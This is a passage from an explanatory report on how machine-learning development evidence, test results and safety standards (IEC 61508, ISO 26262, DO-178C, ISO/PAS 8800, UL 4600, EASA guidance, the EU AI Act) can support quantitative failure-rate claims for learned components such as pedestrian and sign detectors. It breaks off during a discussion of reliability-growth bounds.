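# Turning machine learning development evidence into quantitative safety assurance

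## The problem and the terms it needs

Machine learning lets engineers build functions that they could not write out as rules, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image or reading the signs beside a taxiway. When a vehicle, aircraft or train relies on such a function, somebody has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. Safety requirements usually set a limit on the probability of dangerous failure, per hour or per use. Quantitative safety assurance means supporting a claim that the system meets that limit with evidence. Developers of trained models produce a lot of evidence, from data specifications to test scores, but little of it is in the same units as the requirement.

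Suppose a team has built a pedestrian detector for a delivery vehicle. The team has documented its dataset, the detector is correct on 98% of 2,000 test images, and an auditor has found no problems in the development records. What can the team justifiably claim about dangerous failures per hour?

None of this evidence yet puts a number on safety. At ten images a second the camera delivers 36,000 images an hour, and an error rate of 2% would mean 720 wrong outputs in that hour. If the errors fall on scattered single images, the detector finds each person a tenth of a second later and no harm follows. If they fall together, on one person in dark clothing whom the detector misses in image after image, the vehicle may hit that person. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two cases, so *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) requires that, within any sequence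 of images of a set length, a pedestrian detector locate each pedestrian in the critical range well enough to avoid a collision. The 98% also doesn't show whether the test images resemble the streets where the vehicle will drive. The clean audit establishes that people followed the procedure, but the resulting detector can still fail in the rain.

The detector is a learned component, meaning the part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, together with the processing around that model. Here the processing includes the code that prepares the images and the code that decides whether to report a person based on several images.

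### What development leaves behind

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work on a trained model into four stages. In one of these, data management, the team collects and labels samples, adds artificial ones where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain, and checks the result for gaps. This stage produces a training set, a separate verification set that an independent team can use later, and records of where the data came from and how people labelled them. The paper's criteria for the data are relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. A collection of German road signs, for example, is not relevant to a car for British roads.

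In the next stage, model learning, the team chooses a type of model, defines a measure of training error, trains the model, and adjusts the training algorithm's settings until the results are satisfactory. The outputs are the trained model and a performance deficit report, which records where the model falls short and guides further data collection. Scores from this stage tend to overstate the model's performance because the team has used the same data to adjust the training.

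In model verification, testers turn the requirements into test cases and sometimes into mathematical properties they can try to prove. They also run the model on the verification set. This stage produces a verified model and a verification result, such as the team's 98%.

Model deployment covers integration into the larger system, monitoring and updating. Engineers can monitor the model's inputs, surroundings, internal state and outputs. Ashmore and colleagues ask them to record at least the inputs, so that investigators can later explain an incident. Operating logs have an advantage over all earlier records because they come from real use, but they are available only after people have been exposed to the risk. Each update also replaces the model that the earlier evidence described.

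### Process evidence and measured evidence

These stages involve two kinds of evidence. Process evidence shows that developers carried out the required activities, such as reviewing work, auditing data and keeping traceability records. Measured evidence comes from observing how the finished component behaves in tests or in use. Process evidence can also be numerical. For example, an audit may find that 0.5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, but the detector trained on that dataset may have a higher or lower error rate.

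Safety engineers have long relied on process evidence for conventional software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the aviation guidelines for software intentionally avoid failure probabilities and instead demand rigorous development, with the rigour set by an integrity level, a grade that rises with the severity of a failure's consequences. This evidence is only indirectly connected to failure rates. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write that software fails when it runs, while assurance consists largely of examining requirements, specifications and code that is not running. The examination gives assessors confidence that faults are rare, so they infer that failures will be rare too.

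This inference is weaker for the pedestrian detector. The inference works best where assessors can believe that the software has no dangerous faults, but the team already knows that its detector gets one test image in fifty wrong.

Even in ordinary software, the number of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A long list of corrected defects is good process evidence, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate without knowing how often each defect would have caused a failure.

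Burton divides the evidence for learned components into four kinds: direct measurements of the failure rate; tests for particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to sensor noise; measurements of the share of the model's errors that safeguards catch in operation; and design-time measures, such as stricter criteria for training data. Only the design-time measures do not come from observing behaviour. Burton has developers check their effect through the failure-rate measurements and the tests for weaknesses, so a better training set counts as evidence when those results show that it improved the model.

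### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. Ladkin (2018) quotes the definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because some part has degraded. Ladkin remarks that "random" has no deeper statistical sense here: "It means that your kit breaks." Every other failure is systematic. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the term as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which engineers can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation.

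A cracked lens is a random hardware failure, and replacing the lens fixes it. The detector's failure to detect people in dark clothing is systematic, so the same image will produce the same miss even after restarting the computer or replacing it with an identical one.

Ladkin also quotes a note to the definition that seems to rule out quantitative safety assurance for machine learning. According to the note, engineers can predict the rates of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but they cannot give accurate statistics for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. If every mistake a trained model makes is systematic, then assigning the model a failure rate looks like a category error.

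### How a deterministic model can have a failure probability

A trained model that has stopped learning is a fixed function, so, as Pai points out, an input identical to an earlier one always produces the same response, right or wrong. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes machine learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic and classical ones as essentially deterministic. The two claims are compatible because the randomness in the second enters through learning, before the function is fixed.

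Decades ago, software engineers argued about whether probability models apply to software failures. In *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), a practitioner recalls that many experts rejected these models because software fails deterministically, through human-made faults, and that contractors said their software did not fail. The answer was that the space of inputs is so large that engineers can treat the occurrence of failures as a random process. Zhao distinguishes the assessor's uncertainty about which inputs trigger a failure from everyone's uncertainty about which inputs will arrive.

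The probability distribution of the inputs and situations that the component will meet in use is its operational profile. Given the profile, the failure probability is a weighted sum:

*p* = Σ *w*(*x*) · *P*(*x*)

Here *x* runs over all possible inputs, *P*(*x*) is the probability that the next input is *x*, and *w*(*x*) is 1 if the component's output for *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The component is deterministic in this formula, so the only randomness is in which input comes next.

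Imagine a world with three inputs and a vehicle that may drive a day round or a night round.

| Input | *w* | *P*, day round | *P*, night round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in daylight | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Pedestrian under street lamps | 0 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Pedestrian in dark clothing, unlit road | 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

On the day round, *p* = 0 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. On the night round, the same calculation gives 0.30, although the model has not changed. If the team tests on a set in which 2% of the images show the unlit road, the detector scores 98%. That is a failure rate of 0.02, which matches neither round. If the team knows the true shares, it can correct for this by reweighting the test results. Zhao describes a method in which testers deliberately try failure-prone cases more often than they occur and then correct for the excess.

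Not every wrong output is dangerous. Pai counts every incorrect response as a failure, while Zhao's version of the formula sets *w* to 1 only for dangerous failures. The result of Zhao's version is the failure probability per demand, which is the chance that the component fails dangerously on one randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. This version requires a procedure for deciding which outcomes were dangerous, and that procedure can be mistaken. The team multiplies the failure probability by the number of demands per hour to get an hourly rate. If five pedestrians cross per hour and the failure probability for each is 0.0001, the team should expect 0.0005 dangerous failures per hour.

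The sum must also be limited to inputs from the operational design domain, which is the stated conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to work. Burton computes the probability of acceptable behaviour only over inputs that satisfy the assumptions about that domain. If the operator bars the vehicle from unlit roads, the third row of the table drops out and the toy failure probability falls to zero, but the claim then depends on the vehicle staying off those roads.

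So the note in IEC 61508 does not rule out stating a failure probability, but caution is still needed because the figure is only as accurate as the input profile it is based on. Burton holds that nobody can perfectly characterise the input distribution of a system as complex as an automated car, and that every measured failure rate is therefore an approximation.

Sampling adds its own uncertainty. If the team draws its test cases from the profile, the share of failures estimates *p*, and a confidence bound gives a value that the true probability is claimed not to exceed, with a stated level of statistical confidence. Forty errors in 2,000 images give an estimate of 2% and a 95% bound of about 2.6%. The calculation assumes independent trials, meaning test cases whose outcomes do not influence or predict one another. Pai points out that successive images from one camera break this assumption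 because they show nearly the same scene. Two thousand images cut from fifty video clips may carry information closer to that of fifty independent trials, in which case the correct bound would be much higher.

### Reliability is not safety

A failure probability measures reliability, which is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. A detector that often makes a vehicle brake for shadows at walking pace may be unreliable but fairly safe.

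The opposite case, in which every component works correctly but the system fails, is more troubling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted these signals as a landing, which is what its engineers had been told they would indicate, and shut the engines down too early. The designers had overlooked this interaction between the legs and the software, and a reliability figure for either part would not have revealed it. The paper argues that safety is a property of the whole system and that nobody can establish it by inspecting components one at a time.

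A failure probability is still useful within the limits their objection sets. Where a hazard analysis has shown that missing a pedestrian leads to a collision, the probability of a miss is essential to the safety argument. The analysis has to come first because the formula counts only departures from the specified behaviour, not mistakes in the specification.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The document that joins these pieces is an assurance case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case, which according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) must be "compelling, comprehensive, defensible, and valid". One common notation, set out in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, has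 three elements. A claim is a statement that an assessor can judge true or false, an argument explains the approach to supporting it, and evidence is a reference to the material that bears it out. For the delivery vehicle a small case might read:

- Claim: on the depot's day routes, the detector misses at most one crossing pedestrian in 1,000.
- Argument: testers drew independent encounters at random from those routes. If the true probability of a miss were above one in 1,000, a run of 3,000 encounters without a miss would happen less than 5% of the time.
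- Evidence: the test report, which records 3,000 encounters and no miss.

The documented dataset and the clean audit gave no number of their own, but they support the argument's premises that the draw was random and that the labels were good enough for a miss to be recorded as a miss. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) has a similar arrangement. Verification evidence supports the claim that the model meets its safety requirements, and separate arguments about the data and the learning process are attached where an assessor needs further assurance.

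### From activity to system claim

The chain from evidence to a safety claim has five links: activity, artefact, metric, failure probability and system claim. For example, labelling images is an activity that produces an artefact, the labelled verification set. Testers use this set to compute a metric, the miss rate per image. To convert the miss rate into a failure probability per encounter, the team has to know the operational profile and how the component combines successive images. To turn that probability into a claim about the vehicle, the team also needs the number of encounters per hour and the chance that a driver or an emergency brake prevents the collision.

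Pai works through the chain in the opposite direction, for an aircraft emergency braking system whose learned component looks for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. Pai starts from a safety target, the highest failure probability that the safety analysis allows for the component, which here is 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation. From this Pai derives a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image. The model must therefore find at least 0.9 of the real signs in testing, a measure called recall. The required recall is modest despite the strict target because the component needs to find the sign in only six of twelve images. The calculation treats the twelve images as independent. Pai concedes that they are not, so the developers must verify the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences.

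## What safety standards ask of learned components

Pai's limit of 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation came from a safety analysis for one aircraft function. Engineers usually do such an analysis under a published standard, which also determines how strictly they must develop each part. The three most relevant standards here are IEC 61508, its road-vehicle counterpart ISO 26262, and DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software. All three were designed for hand-written software. Committees and regulators have since been writing further documents for machine learning, and several are still drafts.

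### From severity to an integrity level

Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazardous event on three scales, as *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) explains. Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and rates how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the event could do harm. Controllability runs from C1, where people can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where they can hardly avoid it or not at all. A table converts each combination into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, or into no level. The result depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything lower gives no ASIL.

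If the delivery vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian at town speed, the pedestrian may die (S3). People cross the street on every trip (E4), and no driver is on board to step in (C3). These ratings sum to ten, so the braking function needs ASIL D. An attentive driver who can usually stop in time would improve controllability to C2 and lower the requirement to ASIL C. Lohn expects growing automation to push functions to higher levels for this reason.

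The level applies to the function, so a component can sometimes have a lower level than the function it supports. Lohn notes that two ASIL B components can together provide an ASIL D function if they are properly independent. The team might pair its camera detector with radar, which works on a different principle, but it would have to show that the same conditions do not cause both to fail.

IEC 61508 starts from the risk reduction that a safety function must provide. If the pressure in a boiler would exceed its limit once in ten years, and the company can tolerate a resulting explosion once in 5,000 years, the shut-off valve and its controls may fail at most once in every 500 times they are needed. This failure probability of 0.002 per demand falls in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 2. The calculation accounts for severity through the tolerable rate, which is lower when more people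 could die.

In aviation, a safety assessment classifies the effect of a failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or none. These five classes correspond to design assurance levels (DAL) A to E. The table below gives the approximate failure rates that Lohn associates with the levels.

| Dangerous failures per hour, at most | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 (10⁻⁹) | – | – | DAL A |
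| 0.00000001 (10⁻⁸) | SIL 4 | ASIL D | – |
| 0.0000001 (10⁻⁷) | SIL 3 | ASIL B and C | DAL B |
| 0.000001 (10⁻⁶) | SIL 2 | ASIL A | – |
| 0.00001 (10⁻⁵) | SIL 1 | – | DAL C |
| 0.001 (10⁻³) | – | – | DAL D |
| **Does the rate apply to software?** | Yes, as part of the whole function, but developers normally calculate only the hardware share | No, only to random hardware failures | No, DO-178C sets no failure rate for software |

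For functions that operate only rarely, such as the boiler valve, IEC 61508 has a second scale, which limits the average probability that the function fails when it is needed. The limit ranges from 0.1 at SIL 1 to 0.0001 at SIL 4.

The last row of the table matters most for learned components. IEC (2022), the body that publishes IEC 61508, explains that safety integrity covers dangerous failures from both random hardware faults and systematic causes such as software, and that high integrity means a low dangerous failure rate. The target for a SIL 3 function therefore formally includes its software, but in practice developers calculate the rate of random hardware failures and, for the software, apply the techniques that the standard lists for SIL 3. DO-178C is more explicit, warning in a passage quoted by Lohn that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as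 for random hardware failures". The American military standard MIL-STD-882E contains a similar caution about estimating the failure probability of a single software function.

Engineers treat a level as a failure rate when they analyse the system and as a set of activities when they write the software. The next section covers the empirical question of whether those activities achieve that failure rate.

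Lohn nevertheless uses the rates as a rough guide for AI developers. A component that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to make fewer than one error in a thousand hours, which is only the DAL D rate. The arithmetic is right, but it counts every error on an image as a dangerous failure.

### From the level to the work

The SIL affects how rigorously developers must satisfy a requirement, according to IEC guidance reproduced by Omron. Annexes to the software part of IEC 61508 list methods and grade each by level, so a method may be optional at SIL 1 and highly recommended at SIL 4. ISO 26262 has similar tables. DO-178C instead lists objectives, with 26 at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. At the higher levels, someone other than the author of the work must perform more of the checks.

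The standards build confidence in hand-written code partly through traceability, which means that a reviewer can follow each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. If the requirement is "apply the brakes when an obstacle is closer than 20 metres", the reviewer can find the comparison with 20 in the code. The reviewer can also trace each line back to a requirement, and a line without one may do something nobody asked for.

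Under DO-178C, structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A, testers must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

### Where these activities break down

How the pedestrian detector responds to people in dark clothing depends on millions of numerical weights set by the training algorithm, not on a line of code written for that case, and no reviewer can point to the weights that implement the requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE write technical standards for aviation. Their joint committee began its work on machine learning with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why existing standards do not work reliably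 for AI. A later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), sums up the gap. Conventional certification relies on designs that people make for other people to understand and audit, with source code that traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the training process produces the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs.

Structural coverage fails differently, because it becomes too easy to achieve. The code that runs a neural network consists largely of a few loops that multiply and add. One photograph of an empty street may be enough to execute almost every statement in them, yet the team would learn nothing about whether the detector finds people at night. Different behaviour in hand-written software usually means a different path through the code, but much of the variation in a neural network's behaviour comes from its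 weights and input.

The old methods still work for the rest of the learned component. Code that resizes the camera images or combines several detections is ordinary software. Once training has ended, engineers can also check that the program in the vehicle computes the same outputs as the trained model. Many aviation documents therefore describe development as a W instead of the conventional V, which has requirements and design down the left side and tests up the right. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about hardware for running neural networks, explains that the W adds a second V. Engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the target hardware. The familiar guidelines, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware, remain important for the second V.

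In its early guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", which Aviation Today (2021) described while the agency was collecting comments from industry. EASA wanted to shift the assurance effort to the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the data, and to the learning process and its verification. It said the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on new operational data.

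In the pedestrian detector, the requirement to find people in dark clothing would then trace to a data requirement for images of such people, to the images themselves, and to a test result for that group. The reviewer checks whether the data cover the operational design domain, including unlit roads, rain and the other stated conditions, rather than whether the tests cover the code. This restores a connection between requirement and test, though a looser one. A programmer can inspect the comparison with 20 metres and see that it is correct for every distance, but a thousand photographs support a claim about other photographs only by statistical inference.

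### Road vehicles

Automotive engineers found a gap in their safety standard before anyone wrote a standard for machine learning. Delseny and colleagues recount that during the revision of ISO 26262, between 2016 and 2018, engineers recognised that a vehicle can become dangerous without any failure as that standard defines it. For example, a camera may work as designed and still be unable to make out a pedestrian in low sun. They responded with ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Under this standard, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe or unsafe and known or unknown, and repeatedly search for the unsafe ones and reduce them.

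ISO 21448 comes closer than most standards to deriving a number. Delseny and colleagues describe an example from one of its annexes, which concerns automatic emergency braking. Engineers use field data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, require the hazardous event to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres of driving data they need to confirm it. If such collisions happened once in a million kilometres, three million kilometres without the hazardous event would support the claim with about 95% confidence, provided the driving resembled later use. The limit on how often the hazardous event may occur comes from accident statistics and the developer's choice of what counts as acceptable.

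ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. Developers first derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle. They then specify the datasets, check them against that specification and maintain them, and justify their choice of model and architecture. They verify the model and the system around it through testing, and a separate safety analysis examines how errors in the data or the model could lead to harm. After release, they monitor the system in the field. All of this goes into an assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for measurable requirements, but developers choose the metrics and the values.

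UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, covers vehicles and other products that operate without a human driver. Underwriters Laboratories published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. Its central requirement is a safety case, which must address a list of topics including the training data, the learning process, model testing and changes after release. An independent assessor checks whether the case covers them. UL 4600 does not set a pass mark for the vehicle or its detector.

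It does require safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds attached to claims in the safety case. For the claim that the detector misses at most one crossing pedestrian in 1,000, the company could count misses in recorded drives and set a threshold at which it must reopen the claim. The company chooses the threshold, but records it before seeing the results.

### Industrial systems and railways

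The equivalent work for IEC 61508 has moved more slowly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it describes methods and contains no requirements. It covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. An example of the second is an emergency stop that cuts the power when an AI-controlled robot leaves its zone. The robot's model may have many faults without endangering anyone, as long as the emergency stop works.

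TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can treat under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary properties. Class III covers technology for which no such methods are known. A team with a neural network would therefore describe the properties the network needs, such as robustness, and collect evidence for them from data acquisition through training to operation. The report does not give a failure rate or accuracy that would determine whether a model belongs in Class II.

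The successor to TR 5469, the technical specification TS 22440, will have three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part keeps the three arrangements of TR 5469. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the examples on 11 April 2026. A developer can't claim conformity with the specification until it is published, and an assessor can't certify a system against TR 5469.

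Railway standards were initially more restrictive. EN 50128, the railway software standard that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, accepted AI for tasks such as predicting faults, but only at SIL 0, as Delseny and colleagues report. It did not recommend AI at higher levels. Developers of camera-based obstacle detection for trains therefore had no established process to follow.

European railway law also allows operators to accept a new system by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or carrying out an explicit risk analysis. The French version of the comparison requires the new system to be at least as safe overall as the old one. Learned obstacle detectors have little established practice to follow, which leaves the comparison or the risk analysis. Comparing a detector with a human driver first requires finding out how often drivers miss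 obstacles.

### Aviation

EASA's main guidance for applicants is a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people under their oversight. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and Level 3 systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention.

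The agency is following its guidance with rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a first set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as independent of any particular technology. The consultation closed in March 2026, but as of September the agency had not yet responded to comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

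EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors. The applicant first describes the system's intended function, the limits of its operational domain and the risk it introduces. The applicant also provides evidence of how it collected, selected and labelled the data, and of the model's performance, robustness and generalisation (how well it does on inputs it did not see in training). After approval, the operator watches for declining performance and for data that drift away from those used in development. The agency wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk and to how heavily people rely on the system.

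ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324, is the industry standard that would fill in the details. According to the paper on neural network hardware, regulators are expected to recognise it as a means of compliance, so an applicant who follows it would satisfy the corresponding rules. The standard's unit of assurance is the "machine learning constituent", one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them, which is close to what "learned component" means here. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a process that begins with a hazard assessment of the function. System-level requirements then guide the model's performance, the quality of the data and the development process. The safety effect of a failure determines which objectives the developer must meet and which records they must produce.

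The first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to DAL C. The committee says these limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. They exclude any learned component whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, no matter how good its test results are.

Within that scope, the committee takes what it calls a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on meeting thresholds and accepting some error. Its presentation adds that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes a line of research that rejects such binary terms for systems that sample their outputs from a probability distribution. The two positions are easier to reconcile for a fixed supervised model, because comparing its error rate with a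 threshold gives a yes or a no. The soundness of that verdict depends on both the threshold and the estimate of the error rate.

After a first ballot in 2025, the committee had about 1,800 comments to work through and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late 2026, EUROCAE's page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

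### What an applicant would hand over

Pai's sign detector shows how much work it can take to answer EASA's short questions. The agency suggests that authorities ask, "How were datasets selected, labelled, protected and representative?" Suppose the detector is meant to work at twenty airports, by day and night, in dry weather and rain.

The applicant would need a specification listing these conditions and the distances at which the camera has to recognise a sign. A register would record where each image came from and whether the team used it for training or kept it for testing. The applicant would also supply the labelling instructions and the results of a second person's check of the labels. Version and access records would show that nobody had altered the test set or used it to tune the model. To show that the images are representative, the applicant would compare them with the planned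 operations. If 8% of taxi operations take place at night in rain but only 0.5% of the images show those conditions, the applicant has to collect more images, justify the difference or exclude those conditions from the approved use.

EASA's question sets no minimum share of night images and no maximum rate of wrong labels. The *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year project that EASA funded, proposes a grid for selecting methods to assess whether a dataset is complete and representative. The applicant still has to decide how complete the dataset must be and defend that decision.

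EASA asks how the applicant verified that the model meets its intended function "at an appropriate level of performance", with adequate generalisation and robustness. It also asks how the evidence connects to the safety assessment, and that connection determines what level is "appropriate". For the sign detector, the level is Pai's recall of at least 0.9 per image. The applicant would submit the test procedure, the result and an account of how it derived this value from the safety target. If the model missed 70 signs in 1,000 independent test images, its recall would be 0.93. The true recall would be above about 0.915 with 95% confidence, which satisfies the requirement.

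The average alone would not be enough. If 80 of the 1,000 images showed signs at night in rain and all 70 misses were among them, recall in those conditions would be 12.5%. The applicant would therefore break the result down by condition and add tests with disturbances such as blur or dirt on the lens. The file would also need results on the realistic image sequences that Pai calls for.

### The European AI Act

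The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places obligations on "high-risk" systems, which include many products with safety functions. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. The Act does not specify what the accuracy level or the thresholds should be. Other articles also require training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, the system to keep logs, and the provider to monitor it after sale.

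Article 15 does not apply directly to the vehicles, aircraft and trains that are the main concern here. The Act leaves them to their own sectors' laws, in which lawmakers must take its requirements into account. Article 108 sets out this obligation for aviation. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15. The article is more likely to apply directly to a learned component used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity.

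A set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates from which the obligations for high-risk systems apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

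The delay was partly because companies lacked the standards they needed to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for these harmonised standards, which include work on accuracy and robustness. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities initially assume that it has met the corresponding legal requirement, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

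The harmonised standards are unlikely to supply the missing number. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that standards for all sectors can define processes, documentation and families of test methods but "cannot fix domain thresholds". A universal accuracy requirement would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. Pai's recall of 0.9, for example, depends on the twelve images, the rule for combining them and the safety target. With only three images of each sign, the same model might be far too weak.

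When developers set the value themselves, however, two companies can follow the same document and arrive at different limits for similar detectors. The assessor has to judge how each company got from the system hazard to the model's target, so that derivation becomes part of the evidence.

| Instrument | Activity required | Metric required | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, ISO 26262, DO-178C | Hazard or safety assessment, then development methods graded by level | Failure measures for hardware; test coverage for software | Given for hardware or whole functions; no failure rate specifically for software |
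| ISO 21448 | Search for unsafe scenarios, testing, estimate of remaining risk | Measure of remaining risk, chosen by the developer | Left to the developer; an annex shows how to derive one |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, dataset lifecycle, model tests, safety analysis, field monitoring, assurance argument | Measurable requirements, with metrics chosen by the developer | Left to the developer |
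| UL 4600 | Safety case, independent assessment, monitoring in use | Safety performance indicators | Left to the developer |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None; describes methods and properties | None | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (in preparation) | Requirements under development, with guidance and examples | Not final | Not final |
| EASA concept papers and proposed rules | Safety assessment, data management, learning assurance, monitoring | Performance, generalisation and robustness | Left to the applicant, based on the safety assessment |
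| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Hazard assessment, then objectives graded by safety effect, up to DAL C | Model performance and data quality | Left to the system requirements |
| AI Act, Article 15 and related articles | Risk management, data governance, testing, logging, monitoring after sale | Accuracy, with the metric declared to users | Compulsory, but left to the provider |

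## Whether a stricter development process gives a lower failure rate

Many assessors infer that software meets the SIL 3 failure rate if its developers have carried out the activities that IEC 61508 lists for SIL 3. According to *Software Safety Arguments*, a paper motivated by work in aerospace, developers and assessors both accept this inference. The inference is convenient because an auditor can check the activities, whereas the failure rate is hard to observe. Investigators struggle to identify software failures in accidents, companies keep failure data confidential, and the required rates are so low that failures should almost never occur.

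Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, argues that there is "no technical basis" for linking an integrity level's recommended techniques to its failure rate. Britain's safety regulator introduced integrity levels as a substitute for failure rates, because engineers thought they could not treat systematic failures probabilistically. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels. Bishop argues that the techniques could at best achieve a level's rate on average, which does not establish the rate of a particular program.

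The size of the program matters too. Good commercial practice can achieve about three faults per 1,000 lines of code. The same techniques would then leave three faults in a 1,000-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program, yet both could have the same SIL. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) points out that the railway software standard EN 50128 listed the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the target rates differ by a factor of ten.

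Compliance is also an inconsistent measure of the work done. Fusani and Lami (2014) draw on years of assessing companies against these standards in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*. They report that engineers sometimes write the required documents late, to show to inspectors, and that assessors interpret conformance in their own ways.

McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, looked for evidence that risk varies with the level. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, quote his finding that the evidence did not support the assumption that higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive.

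### A limit based on faults and test hours

Bishop thinks a better process can lower the failure rate by leaving fewer faults. But a count of faults does not determine the failure rate, as Adams's IBM data showed. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, therefore also use how long the software has run.

Suppose a program has run for *T* hours on the kind of inputs it will meet later, and engineers have fixed each fault as soon as it caused a failure. They have almost certainly fixed any fault that causes frequent failures, while one that causes failures very rarely is probably still there but adds little to the failure rate. The worst faults to have left are those that cause failures at a rate between these extremes.

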